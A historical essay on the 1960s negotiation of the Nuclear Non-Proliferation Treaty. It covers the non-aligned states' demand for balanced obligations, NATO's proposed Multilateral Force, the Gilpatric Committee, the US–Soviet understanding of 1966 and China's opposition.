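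Some delegates granted that a fair treaty would bind everyone but said that the nuclear powers would never accept it. Trivedi answered, "Surely realism should be a criterion to be applied to all States." If it was unrealistic to expect the nuclear powers to stop making weapons, he argued, it was just as unrealistic to expect states living under a nuclear threat to be enthusiastic about a treaty that would leave them less secure.

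There could be no treaty without the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas it could survive the refusal of a few non-nuclear states. But the non-nuclear states most likely to refuse were those with a serious reason to want the bomb, and they were the ones the treaty was mainly meant to restrain. Trivedi was right to ask which states would sign as well as how many. He said he wanted "not just any treaty" but one that would really stop proliferation.

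He wanted Article II to say that every party undertook not to manufacture nuclear weapons from then on. The co-chairmen had left Article III, on inspection, blank. If their text named only the non-nuclear states, he would strike out the words that limited it to them. He preferred to inspect the plants that enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and not mines or reactors, because these were no military danger by themselves. India would accept wider inspection if it applied to everyone, so the extent of inspection would depend on what the nuclear powers would accept for themselves.

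Trivedi would ideally have had the treaty contain a specific programme of disarmament, but he recognised that the nuclear powers were not prepared to consider one. He proposed instead a separate article in which they would affirm their resolve to take meaningful measures of disarmament, with a link to the article on review conferences. The critics eventually got an article of that kind, Article VI.

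### A claim about causes and a claim about fairness

Trivedi made two separate arguments against an unequal treaty. He argued that it would fail because states without nuclear weapons would go on acquiring them as long as others went on producing them. He also argued that it would be unfair even if it succeeded. For this second argument he relied on principles for disarmament talks that Washington and Moscow had agreed on in September 1961, under which no state or group of states should gain a military advantage at any stage and security should be equal for all. He said that a draft barring states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, while letting the nuclear powers go on building theirs, was contrary to these principles, and he told the Committee that there was no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other."

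He made a short statement on 27 June to correct what he called misunderstandings about the demand for balance, and it takes up almost all of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). He said the non-aligned wanted the nuclear powers to stop production because that was the only way to solve the problem, not as compensation or a quid pro quo.

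If balance meant compensation, the nuclear powers could offer something other than limits on their own weapons, such as help with reactors or a guarantee of protection. But only those limits would be enough if balance meant removing the cause of proliferation.

Not all of the eight agreed with him. In 1965 the Nigerian delegate said that if the nuclear powers expected others to renounce nuclear weapons forever, they must pay the "reasonable price" that the non-nuclear states asked. Negotiators came to treat the principle largely as Nigeria did. Shaker notes that people later identified the balance of obligations with peaceful nuclear energy, peaceful nuclear explosions and security guarantees, though none of these limits the nuclear powers' production of weapons.

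Trivedi also denied that India was trying to add disarmament to a treaty about something else. Disarmament means reducing arms, he said, and a cut-off reduces nothing. He called it a measure of "non-armament", like the promise the non-nuclear states were to make, and thought both belonged in the same treaty. Equal duties would still have left the nuclear and non-nuclear states in very different positions. In September he conceded that his version would only freeze the nuclear threat at its existing level, and that the nuclear powers already had more than enough weapons to destroy civilization.

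The complaint about fairness had support outside the non-aligned group. Nicolae Ecobesco of Romania, a member of the Warsaw Pact, spoke after Trivedi on 28 September. He said that the non-nuclear states were to accept a series of unusually precise legal obligations, while the drafters thought a declaration of intention was enough for the nuclear powers. A few days earlier, Jorge Castañeda of Mexico had pointed out that the preamble's wording undermined even this declaration, because it made each step of nuclear disarmament wait for a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

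Ecobesco also wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. Trivedi considered assurances about existing weapons a second step. He said the threat came from the arsenals, so the first step was to make sure no treaty licensed the nuclear powers to enlarge them.

### How the eight differed

Sweden's position was closest to India's. In May 1965 it proposed a package made up of a non-proliferation agreement, a comprehensive test ban and a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, spent much of her effort showing that the test ban was practicable. The great powers had left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on how to verify a ban, and in 1965 they still disagreed. The Soviet Union was ready to accept an Egyptian compromise that would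 ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75 and suspend smaller ones, but the United States insisted on adequate verification.

By 1965, good seismic stations could pick up an explosion of about one kiloton from up to 10,000 kilometres away, but few countries were large enough to monitor the whole globe from their own territory. A Swedish memorandum of September that year therefore proposed a "detection club", in which countries would pool their earthquake records. The memorandum did not address the harder problem of telling an explosion from an earthquake. Foster, the American delegate, raised questions about verification in July 1967, and Sweden answered with a second paper. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Swedish delegate Alf Edelstam conceded that words alone could not settle some of Foster's questions.

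Myrdal did not make the package a condition for the treaty. In early 1968 the co-chairmen presented a complete draft that contained neither a test ban nor a cut-off, and she joined the other speakers in expressing "relief and satisfaction", according to a record held by the National Security Archive.

Mexico looked for a compromise from the start. In the summer of 1965 Amintore Fanfani, the Italian foreign minister, suggested that if the powers could not agree on a treaty soon, non-nuclear states might each declare that they would not acquire weapons for a fixed period. The time limit would have given those states something to bargain with. The Mexican delegate, Antonio Gómez Robledo, called the plan "realistic" if a treaty that also put obligations on the nuclear powers could not be drafted within a reasonable time. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament heard this view again that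 September. Mexico thus wanted the same kind of treaty as India but was already considering what to do without one. In September 1967 it proposed wording for an article on disarmament, which Trivedi welcomed.

Brazil mainly wanted to keep the right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as digging canals and harbours. India also wanted this right. Trivedi said his country equally favoured the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons and the "proliferation" of peaceful nuclear technology, and he asked that every reference to peaceful explosives be deleted from the draft. India would accept inspection to ensure that nobody made weapons under cover of such work, provided that it applied to all states. The great powers offered instead to supply explosions as a service. Indian delegates called such proposals "atomic apartheid", and India later used a similar phrase against the whole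 treaty.

The case for letting every state make its own peaceful nuclear explosives was the weakest part of the non-aligned position. Pavel Winkler of Czechoslovakia pointed out that any state that makes nuclear explosives also makes nuclear weapons, whether it means to or not. A state that wanted a canal could buy the explosions from a nuclear power. Another delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament said that nobody seemed to have argued that independent manufacture was necessary for its own sake, and that a guaranteed right to use such explosives on equal terms ought to be enough. Without a ban on making peaceful explosives, a government could have built and tested a bomb while keeping its promise not to make weapons, which is the kind of loophole that principle (a) of the eight's own resolution was supposed to close.

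### What the other side answered

In 1965 American delegates sympathised with the wish for balance but said that the lack of agreement on any one measure should not stand in the way, a position Shaker describes as almost the same as Pakistan's. President Johnson told the Committee in January 1966 that the United States was ready to sign a treaty "applicable to nuclear and non-nuclear countries alike". In other words, both groups would have duties under it, though different ones.

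Washington also continued to propose the cut-off separately from the treaty. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1966) lists two American papers of that year on how inspectors could verify that a reactor for making weapons plutonium had shut down, and another on transferring fissile material from dismantled weapons. Trivedi's claim that the Americans had advocated the cut-off "until recently" was therefore a little unfair. They still advocated it, but no longer held that the treaty must wait for it. They also took their case directly to other governments. Washington sent its embassies across Africa, Asia and Latin America the US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which contained an explanation of the August 1967 draft and a request for support.

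In 1965 the Soviet delegates were still mainly concerned with West Germany. On 25 July 1967 Winkler, whose country was a Soviet ally, made the most complete argument from the Soviet side for unequal duties (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Sixteenth Meeting*, 1967).

Winkler said that mainly non-nuclear states had first raised the spread of weapons as a separate problem, because they did not want to wait for general disarmament. They had also proposed the two different duties. A nuclear state could hand weapons over and a non-nuclear state could make them, so a treaty had to prevent both, with a different duty for each. He admitted that the duties would probably weigh more heavily on the non-nuclear states. But those states had judged the arrangement to be in their own interest, since additional nuclear powers would not make them safer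 and would increase the danger of war.

He added that a limited treaty would not mean permanent approval of the five arsenals. It would leave the main evil in place but stop it from spreading, and he considered that urgent enough to justify acting separately. Tying the treaty to measures that had already proved slow to negotiate would, he said, overburden it. He thought that inspection should also take account of the difference between the two groups.

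Trivedi replied at once that Winkler had begun his account in 1961, although governments had been trying to deal with the problem since 1946 and the earlier proposals had all covered existing arsenals as well as new ones. India and others, he added, had attached reservations even to the Irish Resolution. The record supports Trivedi on this point. India had supported the Irish text of 1960 only as the least it could obtain, so it is misleading to say that the non-nuclear states as a group thought the unequal duties appropriate. Winkler was still right that Ireland, a non-nuclear state, proposed those duties and that the Assembly accepted them unanimously.

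Trivedi also said that no people would accept being told to let others develop nuclear weapons but not develop any themselves. He imagined what a citizen would be told about aggressive neighbours who had built the bomb: "You were more advanced than they were, but you have been good." He did not name China, but he was apparently referring to it rather than to the United States or the Soviet Union.

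The British answered the "problem of balance" differently. Early in 1967 their delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that no treaty can long hold a state to a policy that it believes is against its own best interests. This can be used to argue against an unequal treaty, since a state that feels cheated may leave. But it also suggests that the balance of duties matters less than whether each state is better off without the bomb if its neighbours also go without it. According to an Italian account from the Rome institute IAI, a British and a Czechoslovak delegate also said that delay would not help those asking for more, because their demands would put the treaty off indefinitely.

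This dispute rested on a disagreement about where the danger to a non-nuclear state came from. Trivedi said it came from the arsenals of the nuclear powers, in which case a treaty that let those arsenals grow offered very little. Winkler was more concerned about the next state to acquire a bomb. So was a speaker in the General Assembly's 1966 debate, according to the summary record of the UN General Assembly First Committee. The speaker argued that if one country acquired nuclear weapons, its neighbours would inevitably follow out of fear, so giving them up was the highest form of security rather than a sacrifice. On that view, a non-nuclear state gained most from other non-nuclear states' promises not to acquire the weapons, and the unequal treaty contained those promises in full.

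### Would a cut-off have removed the motive?

In 1961, on a Swedish initiative, the Assembly had already asked the Secretary-General to find out on what terms countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. Sixty-two governments replied. According to the UN summary that Shaker quotes, the condition they mentioned most often was that other states, sometimes particular ones or all those in a region, make the same promise. Some also called for measures affecting the nuclear powers. So Trivedi's causal claim described what some governments said about themselves, but a treaty could meet the more common demand without a cut-off. These were public statements, and a government planning a bomb would not have announced its real terms.

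The value of a production cut-off to India depended almost entirely on China. If China had joined soon after its first test in 1964, it would have had very few weapons, and India would have gained a good deal. But Trivedi told the Committee that China completely opposed signing any non-proliferation treaty. A cut-off without China would have stopped American and Soviet production, which did not threaten India much, and left the Chinese programme free to grow.

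Indian government papers from April 1968 support this reading. *NPT@50*, an issue brief from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes a note of 11 April by M. A. Husain, a senior official who had also spoken for India in Geneva. Husain doubted that disarmament measures belonged in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He nevertheless advised India to keep objecting that the treaty did not stop vertical proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals, in order to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". He also advised against overplaying the Chinese threat, because if China looked like the main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers might offer more security assurances, and Indians who wanted a bomb would press harder for one. He even considered the distinction between peaceful and military explosives scientifically untenable.

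A week later a committee of senior officials recommended that India vote for any proposal to strengthen the disarmament provisions, and then say that it did not go far enough. On 20 April P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, drew up similar instructions, which referred to keeping India's options open. IDSA concludes that India used idealist language to pursue its national interest.

That goes a little too far as a judgement on the whole campaign. By April 1968 India had lost the argument for a cut-off, and officials who had decided against a treaty would naturally look for the best public reasons. The papers show that modest improvements would not have won India's signature that spring, but not what India would have done in 1965 if all five nuclear powers had offered to stop production. Trivedi's complaint about fairness is also no less valid even if India had a bad motive for making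 it.

Israel fits the causal claim worst. Its enemies were its Arab neighbours, and closing every American and Soviet plutonium reactor would not have made their armies smaller. A cut-off could still have denied Israel plutonium, since Trivedi's proposal would have sent inspectors to separation plants in every country that joined. But Israel would have had to join, and if Cohen's date is right, it had an operational weapon by May 1967, four months before Trivedi's speech.

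Sweden best supports Trivedi's argument. American estimators had long linked the likelihood of a Swedish bomb to progress on disarmament. Swedish diplomats spent years working for a test ban and a cut-off, which suggests that the great powers' restraint mattered to them. Yet Sweden signed the treaty in 1968 even though it included neither measure.

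## Sharing weapons with allies, or letting some states have them

India and Sweden belonged to no alliance, so they had to choose between having their own bomb and having none. America's European allies had options in between. The United States already kept nuclear weapons on their territory for use in a war, and from December 1960 until the autumn of 1966 American officials also raised the prospect of a nuclear force that the allies would jointly own and man. A bolder idea was to let a few friendly states have their own weapons.

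### The Multilateral Force

In December 1957, NATO had adopted rules for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Alberque, a NATO official writing in his own capacity, describes how they worked in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017). American forces kept custody of the warheads, and only the President could release them to NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American. In peacetime, allies such as West Germany could own aircraft and missiles that could deliver the warheads, but they could not own the warheads, and nobody could arm the aircraft or missiles before the release.

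By the end of the 1950s this arrangement no longer reassured everyone. The Soviet Union was acquiring missiles and bombers that could reach the United States, and Burr writes that European governments came to doubt whether Washington would sacrifice New York for Hamburg. Some Europeans had the opposite fear, that the Americans would rashly start a nuclear war that destroyed Western Europe. Sharing the weapons seemed to address both fears, since an ally with a vote could argue for or against their use.

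American officials told the NATO council in December 1960 that they intended to create a Multilateral Force. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, announced it publicly two years later, after meeting in Nassau. At first it might have included bombers and submarines, but in February 1963 Kennedy settled on nuclear-armed surface ships. Sailors from several countries would man them under NATO's supreme commander. Any NATO member could join, and nobody could fire the weapons without American consent.

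The fleet's supporters had West Germany in mind above all. West Germany would get more say over the use of nuclear weapons, and in exchange it would stay under American leadership and give up the idea of an independent force. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces most of this support to a group in the State Department known as the Theologians. Walt Rostow, the chief of policy planning, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, led the group and also hoped that a common fleet would help unite Europe. They argued that West Germany, where the Allied occupation had ended only in 1955, would have less reason to want its own bomb if its former enemies treated it as a full partner.

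There was little evidence that West Germany wanted its own bomb. In June 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau surveyed the non-nuclear members of NATO at the request of Livingston Merchant, the diplomat promoting the fleet. It found Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece "relatively satisfied" without a share in nuclear weapons. Only West Germany was "restive", and the officials there who wanted a change were interested in a NATO or European force rather than a national one. The Theologians could reply that this was the right moment to act, before the interest turned into something worse. But after years of American promises, a West German government that had never asked for a bomb could still feel demoted when the promises lapsed.

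Soviet officials said that the proposed multilateral fleet would itself be a form of proliferation. In April 1963 the United States gave them a short draft treaty, with a note explaining that the treaty would leave both alliances free to create a multilateral force. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, answered that such a force would be the first step in the spread of nuclear weapons. He said the Germans would begin by replacing the rule of unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

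This had some basis. In September 1966 Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, reminded the President that several American statements had implied that the United States would not rule out letting a fully united Europe fire nuclear weapons independently. So the dispute was about both what the fleet would be at first and what it might become later.

Nikita Khrushchev may have been willing to accept the fleet. In October 1963 he told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's sharing arrangements as long as a non-proliferation agreement constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name, and the East Germans asked Moscow at least to keep up its opposition in public. Within weeks the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if the Americans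 dropped the fleet. The historian Hal Brands, whom McDonnell cites, argues that Khrushchev had softened his position as early as March and that Gromyko failed to tell the Americans. If Brands is right, a treaty that allowed the fleet might have been possible in 1963. Khrushchev lost power on 14 October 1964, and his successors told Washington plainly that the fleet and a treaty were incompatible.

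The fleet was also in trouble within NATO. France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership. The British disliked the prospect of West German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, made up mostly of British bombers and British and American submarines, with a jointly manned element for the other allies. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, made matters worse by saying that if NATO could not agree, West Germany and the United States would share the weapons between themselves. Johnson warned him against this. In December 1964 Johnson ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies for an agreement, and he leaked the order to a newspaper so that both Moscow and the Theologians would notice. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss attributed the fleet's failure to the British proposal.

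### The case for exceptions

Under a policy of selective proliferation, the United States would tolerate or help some friendly states' nuclear programmes and oppose the others. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015), a draft paper based on American archives, explains why this could appeal to a government concerned with its own power. A friend's bomb, unlike an enemy's, helps to deter a common enemy and may free American forces for use elsewhere. A friend pressed not to build one may resent the pressure or demand a new promise of protection in return. But a friend with a bomb is also more independent and could drag the United States into a nuclear war.

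President Eisenhower believed that the European allies should have their own nuclear weapons, which would eventually let American troops go home. After China's nuclear test in October 1964, one could make the same case for Japan, an ally, and for India, which was unaligned but shared an adversary with the United States.

It is hard to establish how many officials made that case in 1964. Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (2009) that the State Department had been urging the White House to arm allies with nuclear weapons, especially West Germany and Japan and perhaps even India. He cited no document for this, and his only example of handing the bomb to friendly nations was the jointly manned fleet, whose weapons would have stayed under an American veto.

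Rostow's main paper on the subject, *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), points the other way. It took for granted that the United States wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and asked how. Rostow thought that American policy swung between grand arms control proposals and a little pressure here and there. He argued that it would do better to work out the calculation each government was making and then change its terms.

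He listed reasons for building a bomb, such as national pride, a place in the highest East–West diplomacy, influence over one's own superpower and a deterrent in case allies failed to help. The reasons against were the expense, the danger of becoming a target, trouble with neighbours, a general sense that more bombs made war more likely and the chance that a superpower would feel less obliged to defend a country with its own force. Britain, France and China had all found the reasons for building one more persuasive. Rostow thought Israel's reasons were almost purely military, and that little except the fear of damaging its relationship with the United States was holding it back. Japan had strong pacifist feeling and already relied on American protection against Soviet weapons. India had a better security argument for a bomb than any of the others except perhaps Israel, because it had no firm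 alliance, but it also had to consider the cost and how Pakistan would react.

He based his remedies on the lists. India and Japan might accept other forms of prestige, such as scientific projects or a seat on the UN Security Council. Washington might have to say bluntly that a state with its own nuclear force could count on less American help. He also wanted Britain to use its entry into the Multilateral Force to tell the Indians and Japanese that it regretted having built a bomb.

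Rostow thought the fleet could also have the opposite effect. If Denmark and Norway joined, Sweden would be the only Scandinavian country without a nuclear role, which might strengthen the Swedish argument for a bomb. He left West Germany, the country the fleet was mainly for, out of the paper because he considered it too complicated.

He expected a general agreement to achieve little on its own. He wrote that arms control had real appeal in several capitals, but that this appeal was not decisive, and that governments would probably accept such measures only after the United States had dealt with their other concerns.

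### The Gilpatric Committee

Johnson set up a committee on the problem on 25 November 1964, six days after the date of Rostow's paper, and chose Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to chair it. The members included Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA, and the scientists George Kistiakowsky and Herbert York. According to McDonnell, they debated widely and asked whether a strong policy against the spread of weapons would remain realistic or even desirable. An archive summary, *Pages 149-153 from Roswell Gilpatric Personal Papers 9-34-c-4-4-3* (2023), covers a meeting about conflicting American policies, including the Multilateral Force, military aid and Atoms for Peace, the civil nuclear assistance programme.

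The members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation began with different opinions but reached unanimous conclusions. In its report of 21 January 1965, the committee rejected exceptions for friendly states. It wrote that new nuclear forces, even in friendly states, would complicate the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union and eventually threaten the United States directly. It also wrote that American influence would shrink and the public would be tempted to withdraw from the world to avoid a nuclear war.

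The committee admitted that Indian or Japanese weapons might look useful as a counterweight to China's, but it did not believe that the spread "would or could be stopped there." It thought Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably make similar decisions, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to hold back. Another American paper, held by the National Security Archive and containing a programme drafted for Gilpatric's panel, went further, warning that one country's decision might force others, perhaps less technically qualified, into an all-out effort to get weapons by any means.

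The step from Asia to Europe is the weakest in this argument, and the committee gave no evidence for it. A year later the intelligence agencies still expected a new weapons programme only in India. But a president who doubted that he could allow India a bomb and then refuse one to Pakistan or Japan had reason enough to reject an exception, even if he did not expect twenty-five nuclear states.

The committee also disagreed with Rostow about what to do first. It thought that measures against particular countries were unlikely to succeed without a broad international prohibition. It still wanted pressure on individual governments, including economic penalties that the President could impose quickly, and recommended "strong pressure" on West Germany, France, India, Japan, Israel, Egypt and Sweden to join a treaty. It also wanted to revise the 1958 law on nuclear help to allies, which encouraged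 other countries to develop advanced programmes.

Gilpatric's committee held views on existing arsenals close to those of the non-aligned delegates in Geneva. It thought other states were unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons forever if the two great powers continued their arms race. It recommended a cut-off in the production of fissile material for weapons, a comprehensive test ban, and a freeze on missiles and bombers, followed by cuts of perhaps 30 per cent in those forces. However, it proposed these as separate agreements with Moscow and did not make the treaty depend on them.

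The members could not agree about the fleet. Several thought something like it might be essential to keep West Germany from eventually building its own weapons. Others thought closer consultation would be enough, especially if the United States made clear that its troops would leave if West Germany got its own bomb. A third view was that the best restraint was the West Germans' hope of reunification, which a German bomb would wreck. The committee agreed only that work on a treaty should not wait for a decision about the fleet.

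Johnson received the report cautiously. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a memorandum in which his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had "real doubts" about the recommendations, and that there would therefore be no public discussion of the report for the time being. Bundy did not explain the doubts. Rusk may have thought that some friendly states should be free to build weapons, but he also had simpler reasons to hesitate. The committee wanted him to press half a dozen friendly governments and to stop treating his own department's fleet as a condition for a treaty.

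The President forbade anyone to show the report outside a small group of senior officials without his approval, and he never issued the order the committee had drafted to carry it out. McDonnell dates the President's formal endorsement of the findings to June 1965. When the West German ambassador asked about the report in July, Rusk told him that Washington would neither publish it nor show it to other governments, according to a record in the National Security Archive. History and Public Policy Program's *Memorandum of Conversation between Secretary of State Rusk* (1965) notes that the committee had left open whether a treaty should allow arrangements like the fleet.

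### Whether China's test changed American policy

Miller argues that China's test turned the United States towards a universal ban. He finds that in the 1950s and early 1960s, many officials thought one country's bomb would do little to make others build theirs. They could therefore judge each case separately, and they supported nuclear sharing and offered help to the British and French programmes. The test made them fear a domino effect. If a friend's bomb would lead to an enemy's, it made sense to oppose all new nuclear programmes, and a treaty with one rule for every non-nuclear state was the natural way to do so.

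American officials had already pointed to rivalry and prestige as ways one test can lead to another, and he adds several more. A test can strengthen the people in another country who already favour a bomb, and it may create a new supplier of nuclear help. It also shows other governments that the political penalties are bearable and that the technology is within reach. He argues that China's test was especially likely to have these effects because Asia had no nuclear state before it and because China was poor, so if it could build a bomb, many other countries could too.

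The Gilpatric Committee is good evidence for Miller's argument, since Johnson created it because of the test and it rejected Indian and Japanese weapons for the reason Miller describes. There are two competing arguments. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman hold that the superpowers turned against the spread of weapons after France and China had shown them how independent a nuclear-armed ally could become. Dane Swango thinks the treaty's universal form was a façade, and that Moscow's real target was West Germany and Washington's was India. He argues that American officials felt they had enough leverage over their allies. That fits poorly with the committee's list of seven countries to press, which included three American allies.

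One objection to Miller is that the United States had shown Moscow its first draft treaty in April 1963, eighteen months before China's test. In August 1964 the State Department officials who feared a world of ten or twenty nuclear states recommended an agreement open to every country. They argued, in a passage McDonnell quotes, that a Chinese explosion would put "great pressure" on others to build weapons. So they had already adopted the domino argument and drawn Miller's conclusion from it. Miller can fairly answer that they were expecting the test, that their paper was not yet policy, and that what changed after October 1964 was how much Washington would give up to get a treaty.

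His account is less able to explain why the fleet was abandoned. The American draft treaty of August 1965, ten months after the test, still allowed for it, and the President did not give it up for good until September 1966. McDonnell gives other reasons for Johnson's loss of interest. Johnson had won an election in his own right, with a famous advertisement that showed how popular action against nuclear weapons was. He had also discovered that Kennedy and Congress had been less committed to the fleet than he had supposed. Khrushchev had fallen two days before the test, and his successors wanted more in return for a treaty.

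The fleet's supporters had also always presented it as a way to prevent German nuclear weapons. Someone who feared that one country's getting the bomb would lead others to seek it could therefore want the fleet all the more, as several members of the Gilpatric Committee did. Miller's argument is more convincing about why Washington stopped considering an exception for India or Japan than about why it abandoned the Multilateral Force.

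### The understanding of 1966

McNamara found a substitute for the fleet. At a meeting of NATO defence ministers at the end of May 1965, he proposed a committee in which allies would learn about nuclear weapons and help plan their use. American officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of ships and missiles. The committee's ministers began meeting in November. West Germany and Italy got seats on its working group for nuclear planning, along with the United States, Britain and Turkey.

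At first it was uncertain whether Moscow would tolerate even this. The Soviet draft of September 1965 would have denied non-nuclear states the right "to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff thought this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, but he guessed that Moscow might drop the wording if Washington dropped the fleet. In a letter to Johnson in January 1966, Kosygin complained that an "atomic committee" could give the West Germans access to nuclear weapons. Johnson replied that proliferation meant a non-nuclear state gaining its own nuclear force, or the power to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear state. By that definition, neither consultation nor a fleet with an American veto counted as proliferation.

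In June, Dobrynin told Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that Moscow was worried about the hardware, not about the American weapons already in West Germany or fuller consultation. Rostow, once a leading advocate of the fleet, advised Johnson on 2 September to offer a guarantee that the United States would never give up its veto.

Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 September and agreed to have a small joint group draft the first two articles of the treaty. The group worked for about a week. The Soviet negotiators gave up their proposed ban on "participation" in nuclear arrangements, and also the wording that would have prohibited training allies or placing weapons on their soil. In return they got a ban on transferring weapons through a group of states, which ruled out the fleet. Gromyko suggested that the treaty should state only what was forbidden, and that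 it should cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them. Both sides accepted that the treaty would not apply in a general war. That same week, Erhard told Johnson in Washington that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

On 15 October Rusk sent Johnson the proposed Article I with five assurances about it:

- It would leave existing NATO arrangements alone.
- It would not affect a decision to go to war or the creation of a nuclear planning committee.
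- The United States could assign more of its own weapons to NATO.
- Allies could still take part in a multilateral body, provided that it did not own the warheads.
- A united European state could inherit the nuclear status of Britain or France.

Johnson reportedly thought there was "not one chance in a hundred" that Moscow would agree. By December, Washington and Moscow had a text for everything except inspection, and NATO had made its planning group permanent.

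None of the five assurances appears in the treaty. In April 1967 the Americans gave the Soviet delegation a list of their allies' questions with the American answers, and the Soviet side took it without comment, as Washington wanted. Rusk had written that it would be hard to pretend there was a treaty if the two governments contradicted each other in public on so important a point. In July 1968 the answers went into the record of the Senate's hearings on the treaty. Alberque considers the history conclusive evidence that NATO's arrangements are lawful. It is certainly good evidence of what American and Soviet negotiators meant, but the other states that joined had only the words of Articles I and II to agree to, and Russia itself has claimed since 2014 that the arrangements violate them.

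The understanding also created an inequality among non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty put West Germany and India in that same category, but the West Germans could train to deliver American bombs, discuss plans for their use and expect to receive them in a general war, when the treaty would no longer apply. India would have none of this if it signed. The non-aligned eight had asked in Resolution 2028 for a treaty without loopholes, and Rusk and Gromyko each quoted the word "loopholes" to support his own position on NATO.

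### What West Germany and Italy stood to lose

West German objections did not end with the fleet. Early in 1967 State Department analysts wondered whether Bonn wanted to kill the treaty, if it could do so without getting the blame. They concluded that West Germany did not want to accept a permanent place among the nuclear "have-nots", whether in relation to its enemies or to its allies. (They had predicted in 1965 that it would resist at first and sign once the other important countries had done so.)

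West Germany had serious reasons for its position. A war with the Soviet Union was most likely to begin there, and Soviet missiles were aimed at it. It relied for its defense on an American promise that many Europeans doubted. Britain and France, which it considered its equals, would keep their weapons under the treaty. It had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons, and the treaty would extend that promise to Moscow. A promise to forgo nuclear weapons was also one of the few things Bonn had to bargain with. In July 1965 its ambassador linked the subject to German reunification. Rusk answered that the link was new and that the United States did not accept it.

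West Germany lost less than a nuclear force in 1966, however, because even in the fleet it could not have fired anything without American consent. It mainly lost a visible share in owning the weapons and the chance that the rules might one day change. Dobrynin had feared such a change, so no wording on that point could have satisfied both governments.

Italy's position was milder. In 1963 Italy had seemed content without a share in nuclear weapons, and it helped the Americans and British prepare the Western draft of August 1965. But when Rusk worried in February 1967 that a Soviet contradiction would give the treaty's opponents a pretext, he named Italians as well as Germans among them. The history of the Johnson years by ACDA, Foster's agency, lists both countries under the heading "Problem Countries".

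In 1965 Fanfani, Italy's foreign minister, proposed that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons for a fixed period. This would have directly addressed the German fear of permanent inferiority, because each government could have decided whether to renew its pledge based on what the nuclear powers had done about their own arsenals. Non-nuclear states could also have begun making these pledges without waiting for the United States and the Soviet Union.

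But a promise with an end date reassures neighbours less. If a government expected its rival to be free of the promise in ten years, it would have a reason to prepare, and its preparations would give the rival a reason not to renew. The treaty as signed has some of the same flexibility, with its initial term of twenty-five years and its right of withdrawal, but a state must deliberately choose to leave.

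The United States and the Soviet Union ruled out the alternatives in private talks, not through an open debate that showed them to be worse. Rusk told Gromyko in September 1966 that their two countries could not force others to sign, but would be much better placed to influence them with an agreed text. They drafted the articles on weapons first. NATO's members heard about the progress on 19 October, after Johnson had approved the text, and several foreign ministers saw the wording in December. The non-aligned eight got a draft the following August.

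Allies influenced both superpowers. American negotiators protected the existing arrangements and the hope of a European nuclear state largely for their allies' sake, and Polish and East German pressure had helped to harden the Soviet position. But an alternative survived only if both superpowers could tolerate it. The Soviet Union would not accept a shared fleet, and the United States would not delay the treaty for a cut-off. The Soviet Union disliked the American weapons in West Germany but could tolerate them, and they stayed.

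## The case that more nuclear states would not make the world worse

American and Soviet negotiators argued for years about a NATO fleet, but both assumed that more nuclear states would mean more danger. If they were wrong, the treaty loses most of its justification, however many states it has stopped from getting nuclear weapons, because its non-nuclear members accept inspection and a lower status to avoid very little danger. Among governments in the 1960s, China came closest to saying that the assumption was wrong, and it refused to sign. France also refused, but for different reasons.

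### China and the monopoly

China attacked the test ban treaty of July 1963 within a week. On 31 July it called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons and for a conference of heads of government, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

The Chinese government gave fuller reasons in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. It said China would not have needed the bomb if the great powers had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. It called the test ban they had signed instead "a big fraud" because the ban restricted everyone else while the United States went on testing underground. China's aim was to break the great powers' nuclear monopoly. "They have it and you don't, and so they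 are very haughty," the government wrote. It argued that once their opponents had the bomb too, nuclear blackmail would be less effective and complete abolition more likely. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It proposed that all nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, begin by promising not to use nuclear weapons against each other or against states that had none.

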